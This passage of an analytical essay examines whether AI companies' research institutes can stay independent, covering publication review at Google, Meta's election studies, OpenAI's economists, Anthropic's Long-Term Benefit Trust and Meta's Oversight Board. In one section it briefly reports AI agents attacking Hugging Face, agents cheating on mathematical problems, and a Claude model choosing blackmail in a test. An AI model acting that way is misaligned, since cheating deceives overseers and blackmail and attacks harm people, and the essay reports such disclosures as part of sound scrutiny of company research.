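Meta also influenced which results the public saw first. Its researchers expected the experiments on the platforms to show the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those papers first because experiments were quicker to analyse than studies that combined several sources of data. When the first four of 17 planned papers came out in 2023, many headlines largely cleared Facebook of blame for polarisation. Meta couldn't veto the papers, but it could give newspapers its own interpretation of them.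 Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, cited them as further evidence that the platforms' main features do little harm on their own. Both Wagner and *Science* thought he was claiming more than the papers showed.

One of the four papers later led to a dispute over Facebook's algorithm. In it, Andrew Guess of Princeton and his colleagues compared users who saw posts in chronological order with users who had the normal algorithm. Untrustworthy sources made up a 40.9% smaller share of what the algorithm group saw. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm during those months to limit false claims about voter fraud. The "normal" feed was therefore unusually strict.

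Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election. If the changes caused this fall, starting on election day, they affected 51 of the experiment's 91 days. In that case, we estimate that the usual algorithm would have shown people about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and other events after the election may have affected the figures.

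The original team replied that its conclusions stood and that it had compared the chronological feed only with the algorithm in use at the time. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. In Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, Wagner agreed that Facebook had announced the measures but said the researchers hadn't discussed them much. There is no evidence that Meta changed the algorithm to influence the study, and the election gave it an obvious reason to act.

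The academics had registered what they planned to test, but Meta did not have to register changes to its product. An AI company could cause the same problem by updating its model halfway through a study of how much time the model saves.

Companies can also stop giving permission. Meta ran no such partnership for the 2024 election and has made its platforms harder to study, according to Tech Policy Press. In *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from CSMaP, NYU's social media research centre, Tucker and his colleague Jenny Allen discuss experiments that don't need a platform's cooperation. Economists who don't need an AI company's logs can do something similar by giving some workers a subscription and comparing them with others.

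### Publication review at Google

Researchers employed by a company usually need its approval before they publish. The company has legitimate reasons for this, such as protecting trade secrets and users' privacy. In 2020 Google also began requiring researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on "sensitive topics". In at least three cases Google asked authors not to portray its technology negatively, according to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020).

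The sensitive topics included systems that recommend content and bias in Google's own services. A senior manager reviewing a paper on recommendation systems told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they shouldn't hide from the real challenges. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) noted that Google declined to comment. A change of tone matters even if the paper's numbers stay the same. In medicine, too, conclusions matched results less often when a company sponsored the study.

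The best-known dispute over an AI lab's review of its own research ended with Timnit Gebru leaving Google in December 2020. She had helped build its AI ethics team. Gebru and Google agree that the company asked her to withdraw a paper she had written with colleagues and submitted to a conference, according to Fortune (2020). The paper discussed racial bias in large language models, and Google was already using such a model in its search engine.

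Google and Gebru disagree about the rest. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" and ignored too much relevant research. He said Gebru had threatened to resign unless Google met certain conditions, and that Google had accepted her resignation. Gebru tweeted that she had asked to negotiate (MIT Technology Review, 2020). The newsletter Platformer published her email to colleagues and Dean's email to staff under the headline *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*.

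Dean's criticism may have been fair, and a company can reasonably refuse to put its name on a weak paper. But conference reviewers also check whether a paper overlooks important research, so Google could have left the decision to them if that was its main concern. Whatever Google's reason, its other researchers saw a colleague lose her job after a dispute over a critical paper, and some may have chosen safer subjects afterwards.

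In response to anger among staff, Google's research executives promised a questionnaire to help scientists through the review process and said most papers wouldn't need extra vetting, according to ARY News' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had also tightened its rules on publishing research. Some papers faced a six-month embargo, and researchers needed several approvals to publish, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The reported aim was to protect the company's competitive edge, and a six-month delay makes sense for a paper that would help OpenAI build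 a better model.

Competitive advantage doesn't explain all of the reported cases. Researchers said DeepMind had also held back work that showed Google's models performing poorly, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A rival could learn most of what such a paper would reveal by testing the models itself, while Google's customers might learn a lot from it. However, DeepMind had reportedly also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which a company that only wanted to look better than its rivals would have wanted to publish. It may have wanted to avoid controversy.

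### The dispute among OpenAI's economists

OpenAI's case is the closest to the new institutes' work because it concerns research on jobs. WIRED reported in December 2025 that the company had become more cautious about publishing findings on AI's economic harms and that at least two members of its economics team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, had co-authored research on how people use ChatGPT, according to METR, where he now works. eWeek reported that he wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

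OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesman, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that the team also studied where AI might cause disruption. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that OpenAI should still discuss hard subjects, but that because it puts AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes".

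On one reading of Kwon's argument, a company that finds its product is displacing workers arguably ought to help them as well as publish its findings. But if economists have to wait until the company has a remedy to announce, bad news will come out later than good news. OpenAI's published finding that ChatGPT saves people 40 to 60 minutes a day, for example, needs no remedy and so would not be held up.

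The team's place in the company could encourage such caution. Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs and a veteran of political damage control, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Lehane is responsible for protecting OpenAI's relations with governments and the public, and a study predicting large job losses would make that harder. Anthropic's institute has a somewhat similar arrangement, since its head, Jack Clark, previously ran the company's public policy work.

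The public evidence against OpenAI is limited. Much of it comes from anonymous sources, and neither eWeek nor Gizmodo identifies a finished paper that the company blocked. It is better evidence of self-censorship than of outright suppression. Miles Brundage, another former employee, gave a more balanced account when he left in 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that OpenAI's prominence had made it hard for him to publish on everything he considered important. But he thought it reasonable for companies to have some publishing restrictions, and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's own.

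The presence of part-time professors at OpenAI supports Friedlander's claim that the research has grown. It doesn't settle Cunningham's complaint, because a team can produce more research and still avoid the same subjects.

### Awkward findings that companies did publish

AI companies sometimes publish findings that make them look bad. OpenAI reported how its agents attacked Hugging Face. Google DeepMind described how some of its agents cheated on mathematical problems. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model could choose blackmail in a test, and later that its own hiring of junior technical staff had fallen sharply.

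A disclosure is better evidence of candour if no outsider was about to reveal the same thing. OpenAI's report on the attack is therefore the weakest example, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, though OpenAI could still have denied METR access to its records.

Google DeepMind's experiment is a stronger example because it took place inside the company and no victim could have complained. The blackmail result falls in between, since outside testers might have found the behaviour once the model was on sale. By publishing first, Anthropic could explain that the behaviour came from a test. The hiring study is as strong an example as Google DeepMind's experiment because it depended on Anthropic's internal data.

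Most of these disclosures concern models that misbehave. They embarrass a company, but they also show that it tests its products carefully and that its agents are capable, so they may do little commercial harm. The hiring study is stronger evidence that a company will publish findings against its commercial interest, because learning that AI is replacing junior jobs doesn't obviously reassure business customers. But it is only one study, and the company's chief executive had already warned that AI could automate much white-collar work.

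The published findings show that labs don't suppress everything awkward, but outsiders can't tell from them how much the labs withheld. Ten candid papers would look the same whether the company had blocked ten others or none.

### How to find out

Researchers could repeat medicine's comparison by collecting company and university studies of AI and counting how many in each group favour the companies. There are too few studies for this to work soon. If half of the university studies were favourable and the bias were as large as in medicine, we calculate that researchers would need about 200 studies from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance threshold. In December, Anthropic's research page listed 28 posts on economics.

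Registering studies in advance would help sooner. Before looking at a new sample of conversations, Anthropic's economists would give an outside registry their questions, the sample's dates and the instructions for classifying it. If they registered eight questions and published answers to five, readers could ask about the other three. The company would also have to record any changes to the model during the study, whereas Meta's election project didn't require this for changes to its algorithm. The economists could still run unregistered analyses if they labelled the results exploratory.

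Registration covers only studies that are formally started. To detect selective publication, a lab would also need to keep a public record of every paper that enters internal review, with the date, the general subject, the decision and the reason for any delay. Outside experts could read the drafts in confidence and judge, without knowing the company's decision, whether each would be unwelcome to it. If 40 of 50 welcome papers came out within six months, but only 20 of 50 unwelcome ones did, the lab would need to explain the difference. The record could leave out technical papers on building models, which might reveal secrets to rivals, but that reason would rarely apply to research such as a study of paralegals' wages.

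The record would still not include papers that researchers never wrote. An outside observer with access like Wagner's could ask economists each year, and again when they leave, which projects they had dropped and why. Some would give harmless reasons, such as poor data. If several economists at the same lab had independently dropped studies of job losses because they expected trouble from management, that would be much better evidence of self-censorship than a single farewell message.

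## Can governance rules protect an institute and make the company listen?

Registering studies and recording blocked papers would help only as long as the company kept doing it. A company can close its institute, cut the budget or move the staff to other work. It can also leave the institute intact and ignore everything it publishes. An institute therefore needs both protection from its founder and some way to make the founder respond, and a rule that provides one may not provide the other.

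Google has announced no such rules for the DeepMind Institute, and the only related text on the institute's home page is its disclaimer. The Anthropic Institute has no published rules of its own either, but Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a group of outside trustees who can elect most of the company's board.

### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

In an ordinary company, stockholders can elect, remove and sue the directors, which gives directors strong reasons to put stockholders' financial returns first. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may also weigh the public interest, but Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says this status doesn't make them accountable to the public. In 2023 the company tried to address this by giving a special class of shares, Class T, to trustees with no financial interest in its success.

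Class T shares pay nothing, but they let the trustees elect and remove directors. Anthropic introduced this power in stages. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the Trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the trustees would at first choose one of five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, that the directors chosen by the trustees would form a majority of the board.

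The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. The S-1 also denies them any authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). They have to work through the directors.

Suppose the institute's economists found that a new Claude agent would put paralegals out of work faster than they could retrain, and suggested releasing it to law firms in stages. The trustees could advise the board to follow that suggestion. If the board refused, the trustees could replace the directors they had elected. The new majority could then order a staged release or appoint another chief executive, but by then the agent would probably have been on sale for months.

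In 2023, Anthropic wrote that it expected the trustees to concentrate on long-range issues and extreme events, for example by making sure that managers checked future models for catastrophic risks. It didn't expect them to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. Anthropic didn't design the Trust for problems like a gradual loss of junior jobs, which might never look extreme enough for anyone to replace a director.

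### The present trustees

The Trust had four known members at the end of October 2026. Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it and is the only founding trustee left. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. The newest member is Christopher Stubbs, a physicist whose appointment Anthropic announced on 21 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

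Stubbs filled one of two vacancies (UA.News, *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*), so one of the five seats was still empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had joined in January, when Anthropic (2026) also announced that two founding trustees were leaving. He was still a trustee in July, but neither October report lists him. He may have left, which would be consistent with there having been two vacancies among the five seats.

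Empty seats matter in such a small body. With three trustees in place, two could outvote the third and choose most of the board of a company worth about $1.5 trillion.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, but they must consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views. Anthropic said when Bernanke joined that trustees hold no shares in the company and are paid only for their time, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. However, they serve one-year terms, which Morley and colleagues present as a way to make trustees face regular re-evaluation by their peers. A trustee who annoyed the company would soon come up for reappointment, although the other trustees would make that decision.

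The founding group included Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher. None of the four present members comes from that field, though Stubbs has written about whether scientists can reproduce research done with AI. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* describes the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That may suit the institute fairly well, since a former central banker can question a paper on unemployment more sharply than most alignment researchers could. It suits the institute's work on threats and self-improving AI much less.

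### Who can overrule the trustees

The 2023 design allowed three ways to change the Trust's powers. The trustees and stockholders could agree on a change. So could the trustees and directors, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough majority of stockholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe" because it regarded the Trust as an experiment and wanted a way out if it went wrong. The required majority grows as the trustees gain power, but neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave the percentage when they described the Trust in 2023. Those descriptions therefore don't show whether overruling the trustees is nearly impossible or only fairly hard.

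Anthropic's share sale has since changed the balance of votes. Its seven co-founders now control Founder LLC, which holds a single Class F share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trustees don't choose. Each continuing founder gets one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If a majority can't agree, the share's votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders, Popular AI reports. Employees receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few special matters.

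Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Outside investors can't win a general vote without the founders. The trustees are therefore well protected from a hedge fund that wants faster profits, but less protected from the people whose decisions they are supposed to check.

Once most of the founders are gone and the Class F share has lapsed, the board will split into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. This will make a hostile takeover harder, because a buyer won't be able to replace all the directors at once. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on. For now, the founders also influence the choice of directors. Because the trustees control most board seats, stock exchange rules don't require Anthropic's nominating committee to be independent,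 and the company has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

Members of the public can't easily sue if the trustees neglect their duties. The Trust serves a purpose rather than particular beneficiaries, and its founding agreement gives the right to enforce it to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough.

Delaware law also lets stockholders sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against the public interest. They normally need 2% of the shares, which would cost about $30 billion at Anthropic, but in a listed company a stake worth $2 million is enough. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, so a charity with a modest portfolio could now bring a case. It would struggle to win, because the law protects directors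 who made an informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could approve.

The same law requires the company to report to stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public purpose. Anthropic's Public Benefit Report is fuller than the accounts most companies give. But the law lets the board choose its own objectives and measures of success, so directors with a poor record on jobs could report mainly on science. The institute could make this reporting more demanding by publishing measures of AI's effect on employment that the board hadn't chosen.

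### What the Trust does for the institute

In the May agenda, Anthropic wrote that the institute's work would "increasingly serve as important inputs" to the Trust, which had helped draft the questions. This is an expectation. The agenda doesn't require the institute to send its findings to the trustees, and it doesn't specify what the trustees should do with them.

The trustees' 2023 agreement with the company gives them a more useful power: they can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company may refuse in order to protect confidential customer information, for example, or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense, but a draft paper on wages would rarely raise either problem. So without replacing a director, the trustees could ask for every draft that Anthropic's reviewers had delayed, or ask the company to have its economists study a subject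 missing from the agenda. If they requested the delayed drafts every year and published the number, outsiders would learn a good deal about how Anthropic treats unwelcome research.

Bernanke's role connects the two bodies more closely. Anthropic said in July that he would advise on its economic research as well as serve as a trustee. His advice will probably improve the papers. But if the economists complained that the company was ignoring a finding, Bernanke would be judging a dispute about research he had helped with.

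The Trust offers much less protection against closure. Trustees receive notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, so closing a unit that began with about 30 people might well not require notice. The trustees could object afterwards, but the published design doesn't require Anthropic to ask them first.

Jack Clark is probably the institute's best protection for now. As a co-founder he has one of the seven votes in Founder LLC, and the revised prospectus lists him with about 242 million shares. Few managers would try to close a department run by one of the people who control the company. Clark can also take a finding straight to the other founders, which gives the institute an unusually good chance of being heard.

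But the same facts make the institute less independent. An economist whose results might lower the share price would report them to a boss who holds 242 million shares. Clark's protection is also tied to him personally. If he left or took another job at Anthropic, his successor might be an ordinary manager with no vote in Founder LLC.

### How earlier company bodies ended

AI companies have set up several groups to study or restrain their own technology, and many of these didn't last long. Google DeepMind has the longest history of such attempts. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab's leaders spent years seeking a separate legal structure that would limit Google's control over the lab's most powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Two years later Google merged the lab with its Google Brain research group, which tied the lab more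 closely to the business.

DeepMind Ethics & Society, a research unit the lab set up in 2017, had outside fellows who could give advice, but their advice couldn't replace a separate legal identity. Even a condition of sale turned out to be weak protection. DeepMind negotiated a ban on military use when it was sold to Google, but Google later opened its AI to the US military.

Google announced an outside ethics council, the eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, on 26 March 2019. More than 2,000 employees then signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

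OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years, but nobody outside the company could enforce that promise. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved the remaining staff to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

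In October 2024 OpenAI also broke up its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were ready for very capable AI. Miles Brundage, who led the work, announced this in his farewell post and wrote that the company's economic researchers, until recently part of his team, were moving to its new chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. Tom Cunningham later accused the economic researchers of drifting towards advocacy.

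None of these bodies is known to have closed because it published a damaging finding. Google's council collapsed after a dispute over its membership, and OpenAI's teams ended when their leaders left. A rule forbidding a company to punish researchers for their results would therefore not have saved any of them. The OpenAI cases are the more worrying precedent for Anthropic's institute because it depends so heavily on one co-founder.

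Universities close centres too. Oxford shut its Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, after years of difficult relations with the Faculty of Philosophy. Its researchers could keep studying the same questions at other institutions, whereas members of a dissolved company team usually lose access to the models and records they were studying.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, then called Facebook, tried a stronger design when it created its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. In 2019 it put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust, so it can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling. The trust pays the board's members and staff. Members come from outside the company and serve three-year terms.

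A user whose post Meta has removed can appeal to the board. If the board takes the case, Meta must carry out the board's decision on that post unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend a change to Meta's general rules. Meta can reject the recommendation, but it must respond publicly within 60 days.

This gives the board more power over Meta than either AI institute has over its founder, but its binding power covers only individual posts, not the design of Facebook or how the company makes money. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme and loosen its rules on hate speech. The board later criticised Meta for making the changes hastily. Meta could make this decision, its biggest on moderation in years, without consulting the board first, even though the board's members had secure salaries and the right to a response from the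 company.

The board also spends the trust's capital, so the trust is not a permanent endowment, and Meta has had to add more money. Each time the money runs low, Meta can reconsider how much independent criticism to fund.

An AI institute would be harder to set up this way, because the Oversight Board decides cases and an institute produces research. If the Board decides that a post should be restored, Meta can do it within a day. Anthropic's finding that junior employees now make up a much smaller share of its technical hires doesn't give the company a similarly specific action to take. Somebody would first have to turn the finding into a recommendation, such as a minimum number of trainee jobs, and researchers are often reluctant to do that.

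### Has the research changed a company's decisions?

In May, Anthropic wrote that its institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes". It said this might mean, for example, sharing data that the company would otherwise keep to itself, such as the Economic Index, or releasing technology differently, with analyses of cyber threats informing initiatives like Project Glasswing.

Project Glasswing is a better example of the research teams' influence than the Economic Index because it affected who could use a product. Anthropic published the first edition of the Index in February 2025, more than a year before the institute existed. In Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. A general release would presumably have brought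 in more revenue in the short term, so the teams' analysis seems to have supported a costly decision.

That decision is harder to credit to the institute, which had opened only on 11 March, while the agenda of 7 May already mentions Glasswing. The Frontier Red Team had been doing such work for years before it joined the institute, so Anthropic would probably have had the same analysis without the merger. Its managers also had commercial reasons for caution, since a Claude model that helped criminals break into a bank would have badly damaged the company. Glasswing is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic listens to its own security researchers, but weak evidence that it would listen to economists who reported harm from a product working as intended.

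In February 2026, however, a month before the institute opened, Anthropic removed a safety commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy, Mint reported. The policy sets out how the company handles the risks of more capable models, and the old version committed Anthropic to pausing development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safety measures.

A reasonable argument for the change is that a lab that stops alone may only let less careful rivals take the lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also defended the company's wider record. In a reply that Mowshowitz discusses, he listed decisions that required sacrifices from Anthropic, including its delay of Mythos, aggressive filtering of biology questions and its dispute with the Department of Defense. Mowshowitz agrees that these were significant sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations forced several of the decisions.

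Critics weren't persuaded. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement accusing the company of retreating from its commitments. The signatories, who included the Nobel Prize-winning economist Oliver Hart, disagree among themselves on whether AI should advance more slowly.

Whoever is right about pausing, Anthropic could drop a written promise once it became inconvenient, and the Trust didn't prevent it. If an ordinary internal policy gave the company's institute the right to publish, later managers could remove that right in the same way. A right written into the company's charter or a contract with an outside body would be harder to remove.

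The hardest test for the institute may come from its research on self-improving AI. Its agenda includes the question of where people could intervene to slow an intelligence explosion. Mint reports that Anthropic has told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. On Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this, and it won't slow down unless the whole industry does. If the institute concluded that Anthropic should stop using Claude to develop new models for six months, following that advice would mean giving up what managers had just described to shareholders as the core of the business. Anthropic has, however, warned investors in the S-1 that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the public's benefit.

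Google hasn't publicly attributed any decision to a DeepMind Institute essay. This is not surprising, because less than three months have passed and most of the essays address governments or society in general. The essay by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan is an exception, because Google could on its own limit how much unreadable reasoning a Gemini model can do. If Google announced such a limit and cited the essay, that would be good evidence of the institute's influence.

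Hassabis's plan for testing models would be poor evidence of whether published proposals influence Google DeepMind. He is one of the company's leaders, so if it submitted Gemini to outside testers, nobody could tell whether the company was acting on his essay or the essay had only announced what he already intended to do.

### Rules that would add protection

The table compares the protections that each institute has made public with those of Meta's Oversight Board.

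| Device | The Anthropic Institute | DeepMind Institute | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money the company can't take back | None disclosed | None disclosed | Yes, in an irrevocable trust |
| Fixed terms for leaders | None disclosed | None disclosed | Yes, three years for members |
| Outside board | No; the LTBT helped with the agenda but doesn't run the institute | None disclosed | Yes |
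| Right to publish without consent | None disclosed | None disclosed | Yes, for its decisions |
| Company's duty to reply | None disclosed | None disclosed | Yes, within 60 days |

Anthropic could afford an endowment. An institute with 60 staff, each costing $500,000 a year including overheads, would need $30 million a year. If it spent 4% of its capital each year, it would need an endowment of $750 million, which is less than 1% of the $81.3 billion share sale. If Anthropic gave its own shares, though, the institute would lose money whenever its research hurt the share price, so it would need to sell them and invest in something else.

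An endowment would protect an institute's salaries but not its access to company data. Anthropic could stop supplying usage data without touching the endowment, and the institute's economists would then have only the data available to outsiders. The institute would therefore also need a contract guaranteeing it certain records for a fixed number of years. The DeepMind Institute has less need of an endowment or such a contract, because its authors mostly write from general knowledge and its website costs little to run.

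A fixed term for the institute's head would address the problem that ended OpenAI's teams. If the head left early, an outside board would have to appoint a successor within, say, six months, and the company couldn't dissolve the institute in the meantime. The board could include an economist, a trade unionist and someone from a university centre. Anthropic's trustees could appoint the board, so the company wouldn't have to create another independent body, but any weakness in how the trustees are chosen would then affect the board too.

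The right to publish is the easiest of these rules to adopt. Anthropic already lets METR publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from narrow redactions, and could immediately give its own economists the same terms. Google could similarly promise that its managers will never block a DeepMind Institute essay that the editor has accepted. But the editor is also a Google DeepMind executive, so the promise would offer more protection if someone else had the job.

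These protections could make the company less willing to listen. People tend to trust colleagues who share their problems, so managers may treat a fully separate institute as one more outside critic and might stop telling its staff about unreleased models. Clark can influence Anthropic partly because he isn't independent of it. Someone who cares most about influencing the company's decisions could reasonably prefer the present arrangement, while someone who wants findings the public can trust would choose the endowment and the outside board.

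A duty to reply would preserve more of that closeness than the other devices. The institute would stay inside the company, and managers could still reject its advice. But when the institute published a recommendation, they would have 60 days to say publicly whether they accepted it, what they would change and by when. After the study of Anthropic's workforce, for example, the institute could have recommended that the company hire a certain number of junior engineers each year. Anthropic might have had good reasons to refuse, such as a shortage of senior staff to train them, and other employers facing the same choice would have learned from its answer.

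The boss's duty to answer every recommendation in public could also make researchers timid, leading them to recommend only what he already likes. An outside board could reduce this risk by writing the recommendations itself, using the institute's findings, so that no employee has to sign a request that embarrasses her employer.
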